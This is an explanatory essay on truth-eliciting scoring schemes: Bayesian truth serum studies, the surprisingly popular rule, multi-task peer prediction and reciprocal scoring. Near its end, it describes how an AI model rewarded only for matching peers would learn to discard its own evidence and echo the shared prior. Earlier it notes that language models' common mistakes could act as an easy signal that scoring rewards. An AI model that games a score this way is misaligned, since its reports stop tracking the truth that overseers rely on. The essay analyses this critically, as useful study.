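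The first experiment suggests that they might not. Weaver and Prelec later calculated BTS scores for all the groups, including people who had received only the bonus for claims. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23 on average and admitting ignorance scored +0.08. The formula rewarded bluffing because people bluffed more than the group predicted.

Even when the incentives worked, they could only reveal what people believed. In the second experiment, 54 percent of BTS participants claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction" and 43 percent the non-existent film *Sister Act 3*, about the same as without BTS. These participants had probably confused them with "interjection" and the first two *Sister Act* films. One of the largest drops in claimed recognition was for "capacitance", a real term in electronics that the paper lists as invented.

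Weaver and Prelec also compared BTS with a signed oath to tell the truth, while paying both groups for each item they claimed to recognise. The oath group claimed to recognise 52 percent of the invented items and the BTS group 21 percent. In a final experiment, 114 people voted on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to an American arts agency. Support was 44 percent when the vote was binding and 76 percent when it was hypothetical, but adding BTS to the hypothetical vote reduced support to 47 percent. Lehmann reports a smaller effect in a similar study by Barrage and Lee, in which 40 percent supported a real donation and 81 percent a hypothetical one. BTS reduced support for the hypothetical donation only to 66 percent.

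### The intimidation method

Most studies of BTS assure respondents that honesty maximises their score but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and argues that such studies test the assurance rather than the mechanism, since researchers could give the same assurance and pay people at random. He concludes that the assurance makes answers slightly but consistently more accurate.

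Under a proper scoring rule the assurance would always be true, but under BTS whether it is true depends on what the other respondents do. Lehmann therefore thinks the assurance could be deceptive, and worries that respondents will stop trusting researchers if they discover it is not quite true.

Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the threat from that of the scores, using thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, workers tossed a coin five times and earned an extra cent for each "heads" they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 percent tails. The 2,032 workers in the control group reported 43 percent tails. Another 1,822 workers, who read that an algorithm would measure their truthfulness and that the top third would win 50 cents, reported 47 percent.

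In a second experiment, about 3,000 workers rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Both BTS groups, one that saw live scores beside each option and one that was only told about the algorithm, gave reports that looked more honest than the control group's. The difference between the two BTS groups' reported rolls was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm may explain the improvement in the group that saw no scores, and that the threat of an angry god might have worked as well. They ruled out higher pay as the cause, because raising the control groups' pay to match did not make them more honest.

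These tasks measure honesty well but are a strange test of BTS. A worker who tosses tails learns nothing about anyone else's coin. If everyone is honest, she should predict half heads whatever she tossed. Neither answer should then look surprisingly common to her, so in theory she has no incentive to report the truth. Workers who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. Frank and colleagues take this as support for the assumption behind BTS, but it more likely reflects what people who cheat believe about how much others cheat.

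Their third experiment was closer to an ordinary survey. Workers chose how much they should earn for a short quiz on the capitals of American states, from 10 cents to a dollar. BTS changed the distribution of answers, and fewer workers asked for the full dollar. But nobody knows what the distribution of honest answers would have been, so the change was not necessarily an improvement.

A 2012 survey of American psychologists, which Prelec helped to run, had the same difficulty. The researchers asked 2,155 psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers donated to charity instead of paying respondents, and told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were according to BTS. In that group, 23 percent admitted to having stopped collecting data early because they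 had found the result they wanted, compared with 16 percent in the control group. The share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it was 35 percent, compared with 27 percent in the control group. The differences for the other eight practices were not statistically significant by the study's threshold.

Nobody could check these confessions, but it seems reasonable to assume that few people falsely confess to misconduct. It is less clear that BTS itself prompted them. The survey also asked what share of guilty colleagues would admit what they had done, so, as Lehmann points out, the researchers evidently expected some respondents to lie. If others lie, the theory no longer guarantees that honest answers earn the highest expected score.

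BTS has had less effect when people have no obvious reason to be ashamed of an answer or to profit from it. Lehmann describes a randomised survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic in which BTS made no difference to what people said about their health, well-being or knowledge of languages, though it made them slightly less likely to accept a preselected answer. In another study that Lehmann reviews, Schoenegger found that BTS changed responses to four out of seven philosophical questions. But Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, preregistered their analysis, used other questions and found no significant differences. As planned, they treated this as evidence against all but small effects, which they said the study could not rule out. On questions like these, we can't tell which group was more truthful from whether the responses changed.

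Lehmann describes another difficulty, which concerns long-range forecasts. Zhou and colleagues asked experts to choose among seven ranges for future energy prices and scored them with BTS. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11 to 25 percent received a high positive score, as did those who expected a rise of 51 percent or more, but those who expected a rise of 26 to 50 percent received a negative score. Lehmann says that this makes no sense and takes it as a sign that the assumptions behind BTS had failed. The formula also ignores the order of the ranges, so nothing in it prevents a middle range from scoring far below the ranges on either side.

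Lehmann thinks the complexity of these mechanisms is a major reason there is so little good evidence. Respondents may not understand the rules if researchers explain them, but without an explanation, researchers can't tell whether respondents reacted to the rules or to a promise. He recommends large trials of mechanisms that are simple enough to explain.

### Ranking the neighbours in Amravati

The most ambitious test involved 1,345 small-business owners in the Indian city of Amravati. For *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2020; journal version 2022), Hussam, Rigol and Roth put them into groups of about five neighbours, who ranked one another by business profits, household income, assets and how much extra profit each would make with a $100 grant. The researchers then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the participants.

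The average grant raised monthly profits by about 9.5 percent of its value, but grants to people their neighbours had ranked in the top third raised them by between 24 and 30 percent. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found only a minor coding error. The difference in returns shows that the neighbours had useful information, but not that paying for honesty made them share it. The evidence on the effect of payment comes from the questions on profits, income and assets.

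For those questions, the researchers told half the groups that the highest-ranked member would have a better chance of winning a grant. Participants in these groups began to favour themselves, their relatives and their friends, and the correlation between their rankings and the facts fell by about a third. The researchers also randomly chose some groups to be paid under the Robust BTS. They told these participants in a video that reporting their true beliefs would earn them an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage, but did not explain the details of the rule.

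The payments made participants' reports about others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve their reports about themselves. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the reports with a separate survey of each household's finances. This is a better test than counting how many answers changed, but it is far from perfect. Interviewers were trained to confirm by sight that the household owned the assets it listed, but the entrepreneurs supplied their own figures for profits and income. If an entrepreneur exaggerated her profits to both her neighbours and the interviewer, neighbours who repeated the exaggeration would look well informed.

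Hussam and colleagues caution that, because participants didn't know the payment formula, they can't be sure how people would behave after learning from experience what it rewards. Participants also had little chance to collude, because they didn't know beforehand that they would be grouped with their neighbours and they filled in their rankings behind screens. With more opportunity, a group could have earned the maximum score by coordinating its answers and predictions.

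*Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) reports an earlier experiment that directly compared paying Indian farmers for agreement with their peers and paying them for accuracy, as judged by later checks. The farmers answered questions about their neighbours and were told that the answers would help decide who won cash prizes. Farmers who received no payment for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends. Both kinds of payment improved the reports by a similar amount. This is about the most encouraging result available for someone who can't check the answers, although it concerns facts that neighbours could easily know, not events a century away.

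### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The same two reports can also help the organiser decide which answer to believe. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, even if most people chose another. This "surprisingly popular" rule combines answers without requiring the organiser to pay anybody.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 65 percent of respondents say "yes" because it is the state's best-known city, and they predict that 80 percent of respondents will say the same. The other 35 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect many people to get it wrong, so they predict 75 percent "yes". The average prediction is then about 78 percent "yes" and 22 percent "no". Since 35 percent actually answer "no", more than predicted, the rule correctly chooses "no"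 over the majority's answer.

The rule fails if nobody gives the unpopular answer, so in the two-answer example it works only if respondents report their evidence rather than the answer they think is more likely.

Lehmann reports that Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that the rule chose the right answer more often than a simple majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence, across questions from several fields. He objects that these are weak benchmarks, since serious forecasters combine probabilities instead of counting votes. Wilkening and colleagues confirmed the original results in 2022, but in a new study of their own the rule did not significantly beat either kind of vote. Palley and Soll adapted the idea to numerical forecasts, using people's predictions of others' forecasts to avoid counting shared information twice. Their method helped in artificial tasks that matched its assumptions,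 but on college basketball games it reduced the error by only about one percent compared with a simple average.

The rule can choose the wrong answer when respondents share a mistake, just as a majority vote can. Suppose "no" is right in the two-answer example, but a misleading article has given 70 percent of respondents evidence for "yes". If they don't realise that they share a source, their answers and predictions will be the same as if "yes" were right. The rule will choose "yes", and BTS will award 0.53 to everyone who said it. The danger is greater for copies of a language model, which may all have learned the same mistake.

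## Scoring over many questions, and the charge that it makes things worse

An organiser who asks one question and hears "no" from everybody can't tell whether anyone looked at the evidence. If she asks many similar questions, she can compare the answers across them. Two people who report what they see agree more often when they answer the same question than when they answer different ones, but if they always say "no", they agree equally often in both cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, based a payment rule on this difference. They intended it for paid online work such as checking images for adult content, where a lazy worker can declare every image clean.

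### Subtracting agreement by habit

Each respondent answers several questions, at least one of which her peer answers too. For a shared question, she receives

(1 if their answers match, 0 if not) − (share of matches between her answers and her peer's on different questions).

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. One respondent answers questions A and B, and her peer answers B, C and D. Both say "yes" to B, which earns her 1. She says "no" to A, while he says "no" to C and "yes" to D. Her answer to A matches one of his two other answers, so the organiser deducts 0.5, leaving her with 0.5. If both had said "yes" to everything, the deduction would have been 1 and each would have earned nothing. Tossing a coin also earns nothing on average, even if the coin is weighted to give the right proportion of each answer.

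In the two-answer example, 62 percent of honest reports are "no". Two honest respondents match 58 percent of the time on the same question and 53 percent of the time on different ones (0.62² + 0.38²), so each earns about 0.05 per question. The organiser can arrange for each answer to count once as the shared one and once in the deduction. An answer then pays if the peer is more likely to give it to this question than to the others:

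| Her evidence points to | She reports | Peer says the same on this question | Peer says the same on another question | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | "yes" | 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.07 |
| "yes" | "no" | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| "no" | "no" | 0.66 | 0.62 | +0.04 |
| "no" | "yes" | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

A respondent with evidence for "yes" thinks her peer will probably say "no", but she thinks it less likely than usual, which makes "yes" the better report. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior or ask for predictions, and the rule works with as few as two respondents and three questions. It also rewards effort. If a respondent raises her accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, her expected pay doubles, even if her peer's accuracy stays at 70 percent.

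Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than honest effort, provided respondents can't tell the questions apart before working on them. Constant answers remain an equilibrium, because someone whose peers all say "no" earns nothing whatever she does. But a few trusted raters who always report honestly are enough to eliminate this equilibrium, even if the organiser doesn't know who they are. An honest respondent then earns something whenever her peer is a trusted rater, while a lazy one still earns nothing. This gain may be tiny. If one peer in a hundred is trusted and everyone's evidence is as in the example, honesty earns about 0.0005 per question, so the organiser would have to increase the payments a great deal to compensate for any effort.

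### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward people for reporting similar answers as the same one. For example, if students grade each other's essays from 1 to 5, a student who thinks an essay deserves a 1 will expect her peer to give it a 1 or a 2. Both students then score higher by writing "1" whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

Shnayder and colleagues fix this with a mechanism called *correlated agreement*. The organiser counts a pair of answers as a match if it turns up more often when two people answer the same question than when they answer different ones, so a 1 and a 2 may match just as two 1s do. As before, she pays for matches on the shared question and deducts for matches on different questions.

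The proof that honesty pays best starts with how often each pair of honest answers occurs on the same question, minus how often it would occur on different questions. Honest respondents earn the sum of all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. Any other strategy earns the same at best, and earns less if it leaves out positive differences or adds negative ones. If either respondent always gives the same answer, the differences cancel and the pay is zero.

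Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses to see how much the change matters. The simpler rule is safe only if each grade makes every other grade less likely. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

Correlated agreement also fails to penalise some false reports. If "monkey" and "ape" are positively correlated with exactly the same answers from peers, a respondent who calls every ape a monkey loses nothing. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. The organiser also has to know these patterns. She can estimate them from one half of the questions and use them to score the other half, but the guarantee that Shnayder and colleagues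 prove requires a number of questions that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each respondent for the *mutual information* between her reports and her peer's, meaning how much one set of reports helps to predict the other. The best-known measure is

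sum over all pairs of answers of P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the share of questions on which she says *a* and her peer says *b*, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares on which each gives that answer. The unit is the bit. Unrelated reports share 0 bits, and two people who always agree on yes/no questions with evenly divided answers share 1 bit.

Under this scheme a respondent can't raise her pay by garbling her evidence, whether she hides some of it, adds noise or merges answers. Her report is connected to her peer's only through her evidence. Anyone who had the evidence could garble it too, so the garbled version can't be a better guide to the peer's report than the evidence itself. This is called the data processing inequality. In the two-answer example, honest reports share about 0.0085 bits of information. If one respondent reports "no" half the time when her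 evidence points to "yes", this falls to 0.0032 bits.

The argument holds whatever the peer does with his own evidence, so honesty is a dominant strategy, although it only ties with other strategies if the peer's reports are uninformative. Honesty is not dominant under the 2005 method or the Bayesian truth serum. Kong and Schoenebeck also show that both methods, and the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, can be derived from the same idea.

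However, their proof assumes infinitely many questions, because the organiser has to estimate the shares from the reports. With 50 questions, two people tossing fair coins would appear by chance to share about 0.014 bits on average, which is more than honest respondents in the two-answer example really share.

### Inverted answers and unlike questions

As with the Bayesian truth serum, a group can swap "yes" and "no" throughout without losing any pay. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly better than every such relabelling without knowing the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider swapping answers unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that people would have to coordinate on it for no benefit. The organiser can also detect the swap if she knows which answer should be more common. In the two-answer example, she would see 62 percent "yes" instead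 of 62 percent "no", but if the priors were even, she would see no difference.

The need for similar questions is a more serious obstacle for forecasting. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) says that multi-question mechanisms assume the questions are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. A thousand photographs to label may come close to this, but a list of long-range forecasts usually mixes different kinds of questions. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that respondents do not generally have several identical and independent signals.

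Suppose half the questions on such a list concern events that everyone thinks very unlikely, and the other half near-certainties. Respondents who do no research will say "no" to the first half and "yes" to the second. Their answers will match every time on the same question and half the time on different ones, so they will earn 0.5 per question, about ten times as much as honest respondents in the two-answer example. The organiser could group questions about events that look equally likely beforehand, but she would then need many questions of each kind.

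### Agreeing on the length of the essay

Even when the questions are alike, respondents may notice something about them that the organiser doesn't care about. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) base a general objection on this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They point out that earlier proofs assume each respondent has only one piece of information about each question. A student grading an essay has many, including its length and formatting, which she and the other graders can see at a glance.

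Such an easy signal may earn a much higher reward than careful reading. Suppose half of the essays are good, and a student who reads one carefully judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that half of the essays look long, two students agree 90 percent of the time on whether an essay looks long, and length is unrelated to quality.

| What both students report | How often they agree | Pay under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh | Mutual information |
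|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, after careful reading | 58% | 0.08 | 0.02 bits |
| Length, after a glance | 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |

Reporting length earns five times the reward under one rule and nearly thirty times under the other. Careful readers would have to be right about 95 percent of the time to agree as often as those who report length. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because length is not a garbled version of what the student learned by reading. It implies that she should report her evidence faithfully, but it doesn't settle which evidence she should gather.

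Honest reading is still an equilibrium, since a student who reports length while everyone else reports quality earns nothing. But it is fragile, because under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule she earns more by reporting length if more than one in six of her peers do, even if reading takes her no effort.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every mechanism that works without knowledge of the prior and with any number of respondents from three upwards. For each such mechanism, there are situations in which all respondents prefer reporting a signal that takes little effort to reporting the truth. The organiser sees only the reports, so if the mechanism can draw out two kinds of evidence, she can't tell which kind she is paying for. The useless kind may happen to pay more. Even if both pay the same, all respondents are better off reporting the useless kind when the useful kind takes effort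 to obtain.

People who use peer scores to identify good forecasters face a similar danger. *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) warns that checking predictions against the majority opinion may pick out the experts who are best at predicting the majority. If the peers are language models, their shared mistakes could act as a low-effort signal. A later section looks at how often models make the same mistakes.

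### Checking a few answers instead

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant, grade some of the essays. The organiser compares the students' reports on those essays with the assistant's grades. She can then pay for the unchecked essays by peer prediction or pay a flat amount for them. Gao and colleagues prove that in many cases peer prediction requires more checks than the flat payment.

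The essay example shows why. Suppose the assistant is always right, reading an essay takes a student effort worth 0.02, and the organiser scores checked essays by the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, with the assistant as the peer. A careful reader earns 0.20 for each checked essay, and a student who reports length earns nothing.

With flat pay for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile if the chance of a check times 0.20 is at least 0.02, so checking 10 percent of the essays is enough, whatever the other students do. If the organiser uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays, a group that agrees on length earns 0.40 on each of them, while an honest group earns 0.08. The organiser must then check about 65 percent of the essays before the honest group comes out ahead. The required rate is higher because the checks must outweigh what the whole group can earn by coordinating, as well as make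 reading worthwhile for each student.

Their theorem applies if the best effortless strategy is an equilibrium without checks and rewards everyone more than honesty does, even if respondents don't mind the effort. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, correlated agreement, the Robust BTS with a symmetric scoring rule, and the other mechanisms of this type that they knew of, assuming a low-effort signal that all respondents see identically and that is equally likely to suggest any possible answer. A checked respondent must also gain enough from careful work to justify the effort. They count only the cost of checks and treat rewards as free, which suits grades and online badges better than cash.

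They add that they had already used checks with flat pay for peer grading in a large class, and that this approach worked well over three years.

### The case for keeping peer prediction

Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call it "seemingly pervasive". They reply that correlated agreement remains safe if the intended evidence varies enough between questions, and respondents agree on it strongly enough, for it to score higher than any alternative. Careful reading in the essay example falls far short of this, scoring 0.08 against 0.40. An organiser would also find the condition hard to verify, because she can't list everything respondents might notice.

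Dasgupta and Ghosh had argued three years earlier that random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed, but they left out the formal argument. Their result about trusted raters, which seems to require hardly any checking, assumes that people who make no effort guess at random, so it doesn't cover people who make no effort but all look at the same cue.

It may be better to treat respondents differently from one another. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and the students in each layer serve as the peers for those below. If the students at the top have enough reason to be honest, so does everyone else, and honesty is the only equilibrium. The scheme requires students to know which layer they are in.

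The comparison of checking rates also sets a demanding standard, because it requires honesty to be the best equilibrium for the whole group. If students in the essay example already expect one another to read carefully, peer prediction gives each of them 0.08 for work that costs 0.02, without any checks. Flat pay without checks gives them no reason to read. This matters for questions that nobody can check, such as a forecast about the year 2100, where the only "trusted grade" is a forecast from someone else whom the organiser has independent reasons to believe.

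### Which learners end up honest

All these results concern people who reason about their pay and stick to a strategy. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, instead study two respondents who learn from experience as they answer an endless series of similar yes/no questions. In each round, the organiser pays each learner for matching the other's current answer and deducts pay for matching the other's previous one. A learner can report its evidence honestly, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no".

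A common standard for a good learner is that it has no regret, meaning that in the long run it earns on average at least as much as any single fixed strategy would have. Feng and colleagues prove that two learners can meet this standard while following a prearranged list of answers that ignores the evidence, under any mechanism that bases each payment on a limited number of recent rounds.

The result is better for learners that keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned. Such a learner chooses by a fixed formula that treats all strategies alike, favours higher totals and almost always picks a strategy whose lead is large enough. This family includes versions of some standard algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, in which the probability of choosing a strategy rises exponentially with its total. With probability 1, two such learners end up either both honest or both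 inverting their evidence.

Constant answers lose because their totals can't grow. If a learner always says "yes", each "yes" from its peer counts once in its favour and, a round later, once against it, so its total never rises above 1. Honesty with an honest peer gains 0.08 per round in the essay example, or about 80 over a thousand rounds. As honesty gains more for both learners, they choose it more often, which makes it gain still more. Inversion reinforces itself in the same way if both learners invert, so learners that start with no preference may settle on either.

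The guarantee has some gaps. Feng and colleagues added a condition after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the published theorem. It requires that a learner's chance of choosing anything but the leading strategy shrink fast enough as that strategy's lead grows. Without this condition, they can show that the chance tends to zero but not that the learners eventually stop switching. They also assume that two "yes" signals and two "no" signals are each more common than either kind of mismatch. This holds in the essay example but not in the two-answer example, where both respondents see evidence for "yes" 17 percent of the time and each kind of mismatch occurs 21 percent of the time. Their simulations can't confirm the theorem, because the simulated signals broke this assumption and the plotted measure also counted learners that had settled on the same constant answer.

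The learners also had no low-effort signal to report, such as the length of the essay. Reporting length would gain 0.40 per round whenever both learners did it, five times as much as honesty gains, and this strategy could reinforce itself in the same way but faster.

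## Reciprocal scoring: the 2021 accuracy experiment and the COVID-19 tournament

When nobody can check an answer, the best substitute may be a forecast from someone who has been right about other things. In October 2021 Karger and colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposed a payment scheme based on this idea, called reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. In 2022 Karger and colleagues recommended the method for long-range scenarios, including existential risks.

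Because reciprocal scoring doesn't require an observed outcome, the organiser can ask directly about cause and effect. She asks how many people will die as things stand, and how many would die if the government imposed a mask mandate immediately and nothing else changed. The difference is an estimate of the mandate's effect on deaths. Forecasters don't have to consider how bad the epidemic would have to get before a government acted, a consideration that distorts estimates of the effect in ordinary conditional forecasts.

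### Keynes's newspaper competition

Economists call this kind of game a beauty contest. Its most famous description is a warning from Keynes, who compared professional investors to people entering a newspaper competition in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Entrants choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. An entrant therefore ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects the others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes thought investors had reached the point of guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that some went further.

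He also accepted that some investors try to work out what a company is worth, and said it makes a vast difference whether they or the game-players predominate. Reciprocal scoring also depends on most entrants trying to work out the right answer, and its organiser tries to ensure this by choosing who enters.

### One honest forecaster among the lazy

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do some serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. They win a large prize if they all give the same figure, and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three figures is an equilibrium, and the organiser can't recognise the good one because she doesn't know what serious modelling would show.

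Suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does. They can win only by matching her, so they have to do the work too, and 500 million becomes the only equilibrium. Karger and colleagues add that this would hold for a million forecasters, even if nobody knew which of them always did the work.

However, it holds only because everyone loses the prize if one person answers differently. The recommended scheme instead pays forecasters for closeness to the other team's median, and one unusual answer barely affects a median. If 11 of the 12 people on each team say 0 and the twelfth says 500 million, both medians are 0 and the lazy forecasters collect the full prize. Honest forecasters would have to make up at least half of one team to remove this equilibrium.

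An average would be more sensitive than a median to one person's answer. If a team of 12 has one Anna and everybody else gives the same lower figure, the team's average is always slightly above that figure. The people paid to match it would want to go slightly higher, and the only stable outcome is for everybody to answer 500 million, although the gain from each small step might not justify the research. But an average also lets one absurd answer move everybody's target, which is why Karger and colleagues chose the median.

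The example also assumes that anyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same figure. In practice, careful people find different evidence and disagree.

### Four ways to game the score

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which a forecaster might depart from her honest best guess. For example, she may think the other team is too optimistic about pandemics and lower her own forecast to match. The researchers propose recruiting people whose records show little bias, so that nobody has a reason to make such adjustments. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that weak forecasters would otherwise make everyone's forecasts worse, because strong forecasters would correctly predict the weak forecasters' answers and give those answers themselves. The strong forecasters must therefore know that the others are good, and that the others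 know this too.

A forecaster may also have information that the other team lacks, such as an untranslated article in a language few people read. If the article won't affect the other team's median, she does best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each member has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, a team of 50 would miss it 0.5 percent of the time, and a team of 12, the size they used for COVID-19, would miss it 28 percent of the time. A member who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

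To discourage laziness, they suggest choosing people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, and having outside judges reward the best written reasoning. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on a number in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, watching how forecasters reason, adding more teams, or scoring each person against randomly chosen members of the other teams.

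These precautions seem sensible for a tournament, but most of them concern how people are chosen and supervised, so they give little reason to trust the score by itself.

### What a shared starting point does

Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for honesty. In their model, each forecaster obtains an unbiased but noisy estimate of the true number, and more effort makes the estimate more precise. Apart from the cost of effort, she loses

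*a* × (her forecast − the truth)² + *p* × (her forecast − the average forecast)²,

where *a* is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake and *p* is the size of the prize for closeness. She does best to report a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

(*a* × expected truth + *p* × expected average forecast) / (*a* + *p*).

They assume a flat prior, meaning that forecasters consider every number equally likely before they see any evidence. A forecaster's own estimate is then her best guess of the truth and, if the others report their estimates, of the average forecast. Both parts of the formula give the same number, so she reports it.

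Forecasters usually start with some idea of the answer, though, and much of it is common to them all. Suppose they share an informative prior, and an honest forecaster would give her own evidence a weight of *w* and the prior a weight of 1 − *w*. If the evidence is as precise as the prior, *w* is 0.5. To see what the prize does, suppose the other forecasters give their evidence a weight of *k*. In a large group their evidence averages out at the truth, and her estimate of the truth gives her own evidence a weight of *w*. Her evidence therefore has a weight of *k* × *w* in her prediction of their average. Putting this into the formula, and requiring that she give her evidence the same weight as everyone else does, leads to

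*k* = *a* × *w* / (*a* + *p* × (1 − *w*)).

With a flat prior, *w* and *k* are both 1, as Karger and colleagues found. If the prior is not flat, *k* is below *w* whenever there is a prize. Each forecaster moves her forecast towards the shared prior because she expects the others' forecasts to be nearer to it than her own evidence is.

Suppose the true number of deaths will be 300,000, everybody has seen a published model that predicts 200,000, and *w* is 0.5. The table gives both the weight a forecaster puts on their own evidence and the average forecast of a large group. In the middle columns, all forecasters receive the prize for closeness. In the last two, they try to match a separate panel that is paid only for accuracy and therefore reports honestly.

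| Prize for closeness | Weight, matching each other | Average forecast | Weight, matching an honest panel | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 250,000 | 0.50 | 250,000 |
| Equal to care for truth | 0.33 | 233,000 | 0.38 | 238,000 |
| Three times care for truth | 0.20 | 220,000 | 0.31 | 231,000 |
| Closeness is all that matters | 0 | 200,000 | 0.25 | 225,000 |

Even honest forecasters give estimates that are too low here, because they sensibly give some weight to the published model. An organiser who knew the prior and the weights could correct for this by extrapolating from 250,000 or 233,000 back to 300,000. She could not do so if forecasters gave no weight to their own information, because their estimates would then contain none of it.

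The bottom row applies to an AI model trained on this score alone, because its reward has no separate term for truth. Training would lower the weight the model puts on evidence in small steps rather than through reasoning. That weight would keep falling towards zero if the model's peers were learning in the same way, but would stop at 0.25 if they were a fixed panel already trained for accuracy.

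When only closeness matters, any number that everybody agrees on is an equilibrium, but Waggoner and Chen explain why the shared expectation is the likely one. They imagine a player who starts with an honest estimate, works out the best reply to it, then the best reply to that reply, and so on. If the players are estimating an average and are penalized by the squared distance between their answers, this reasoning always leads to the estimate based on common knowledge alone. In the example, the weight on private evidence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on toward zero. The reasoning is not guaranteed to lead to that estimate when the question asks for a median or the most likely answer, as in the three-state example described earlier, where both players end up always answering A.

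A larger prize may also fail to increase effort. It does increase effort when the prior is flat, as Karger and colleagues argue. But in the example, a given reduction in uncertainty is worth 11 percent less to a forecaster when the prize matters to her as much as the truth than when there is no prize, and 36 percent less when the prize is three times as large. The other forecasters rely less on their evidence as the prize grows, so hers becomes less useful for predicting their forecasts. If she is trying to match an honest panel, the same reduction is worth about 13 percent more with the smaller prize and 56 percent more with the larger one.

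### Evidence from the economics of beauty contests

The formula for *k* also applies outside forecasting. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) derives the same weights for people who want to act on the true state of the economy but also to act like one another. Public information, such as a central bank's announcement, takes the place of the prior.

Morris and Shin conclude that better public information can do harm if people care enough about matching each other and already have good private information. They also note that overreliance on public information is worse for somebody who relies on the group's average, because private errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but an error in the public information affects everyone in the same direction. An organiser who takes the median of a team's forecasts faces much the same problem.

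Reciprocal scoring can also affect which sources forecasters choose to study. Karger and colleagues adapted their model from *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (Myatt and Wallace, 2012), in which players decide how much attention to pay to each of several sources. The sources differ in how accurate they are and how easy they are to understand. Players attend to the clearest sources even when these are inaccurate, and they consult fewer sources as matching each other becomes more important. A forecaster might therefore rely on a widely reported projection instead of a messy data set that every reader would interpret differently. Like essay length in peer grading, the projection gives people a way to match each other's answers, although it usually has at least some bearing on the correct one.

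Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *Clarity Trumps Content*, Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) offered pairs of players two sources that cost the same and were equally useful for estimating the true number. One was more accurate, but two people were less likely to read it the same way. When matching each other mattered a lot, players ignored that source, even when information was cheap enough that theory predicted they would buy both. But when the experimenters gave them information from both sources, players relied on the less clear one more than theory predicted, as if they reasoned only a couple of steps ahead. People may therefore shade their forecasts less than the formula implies once they have such evidence, but have less reason to look for it.

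### The accuracy experiment

Karger and colleagues first tested their method on questions whose answers could later be checked. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked people recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, to forecast ten numbers for 30 June. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, an American share index, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes. For each question, participants gave the five values they thought the true number had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The researchers excluded 195 participants for failing checks, hurrying or giving impossible answers, which left 1,284 for the analysis.

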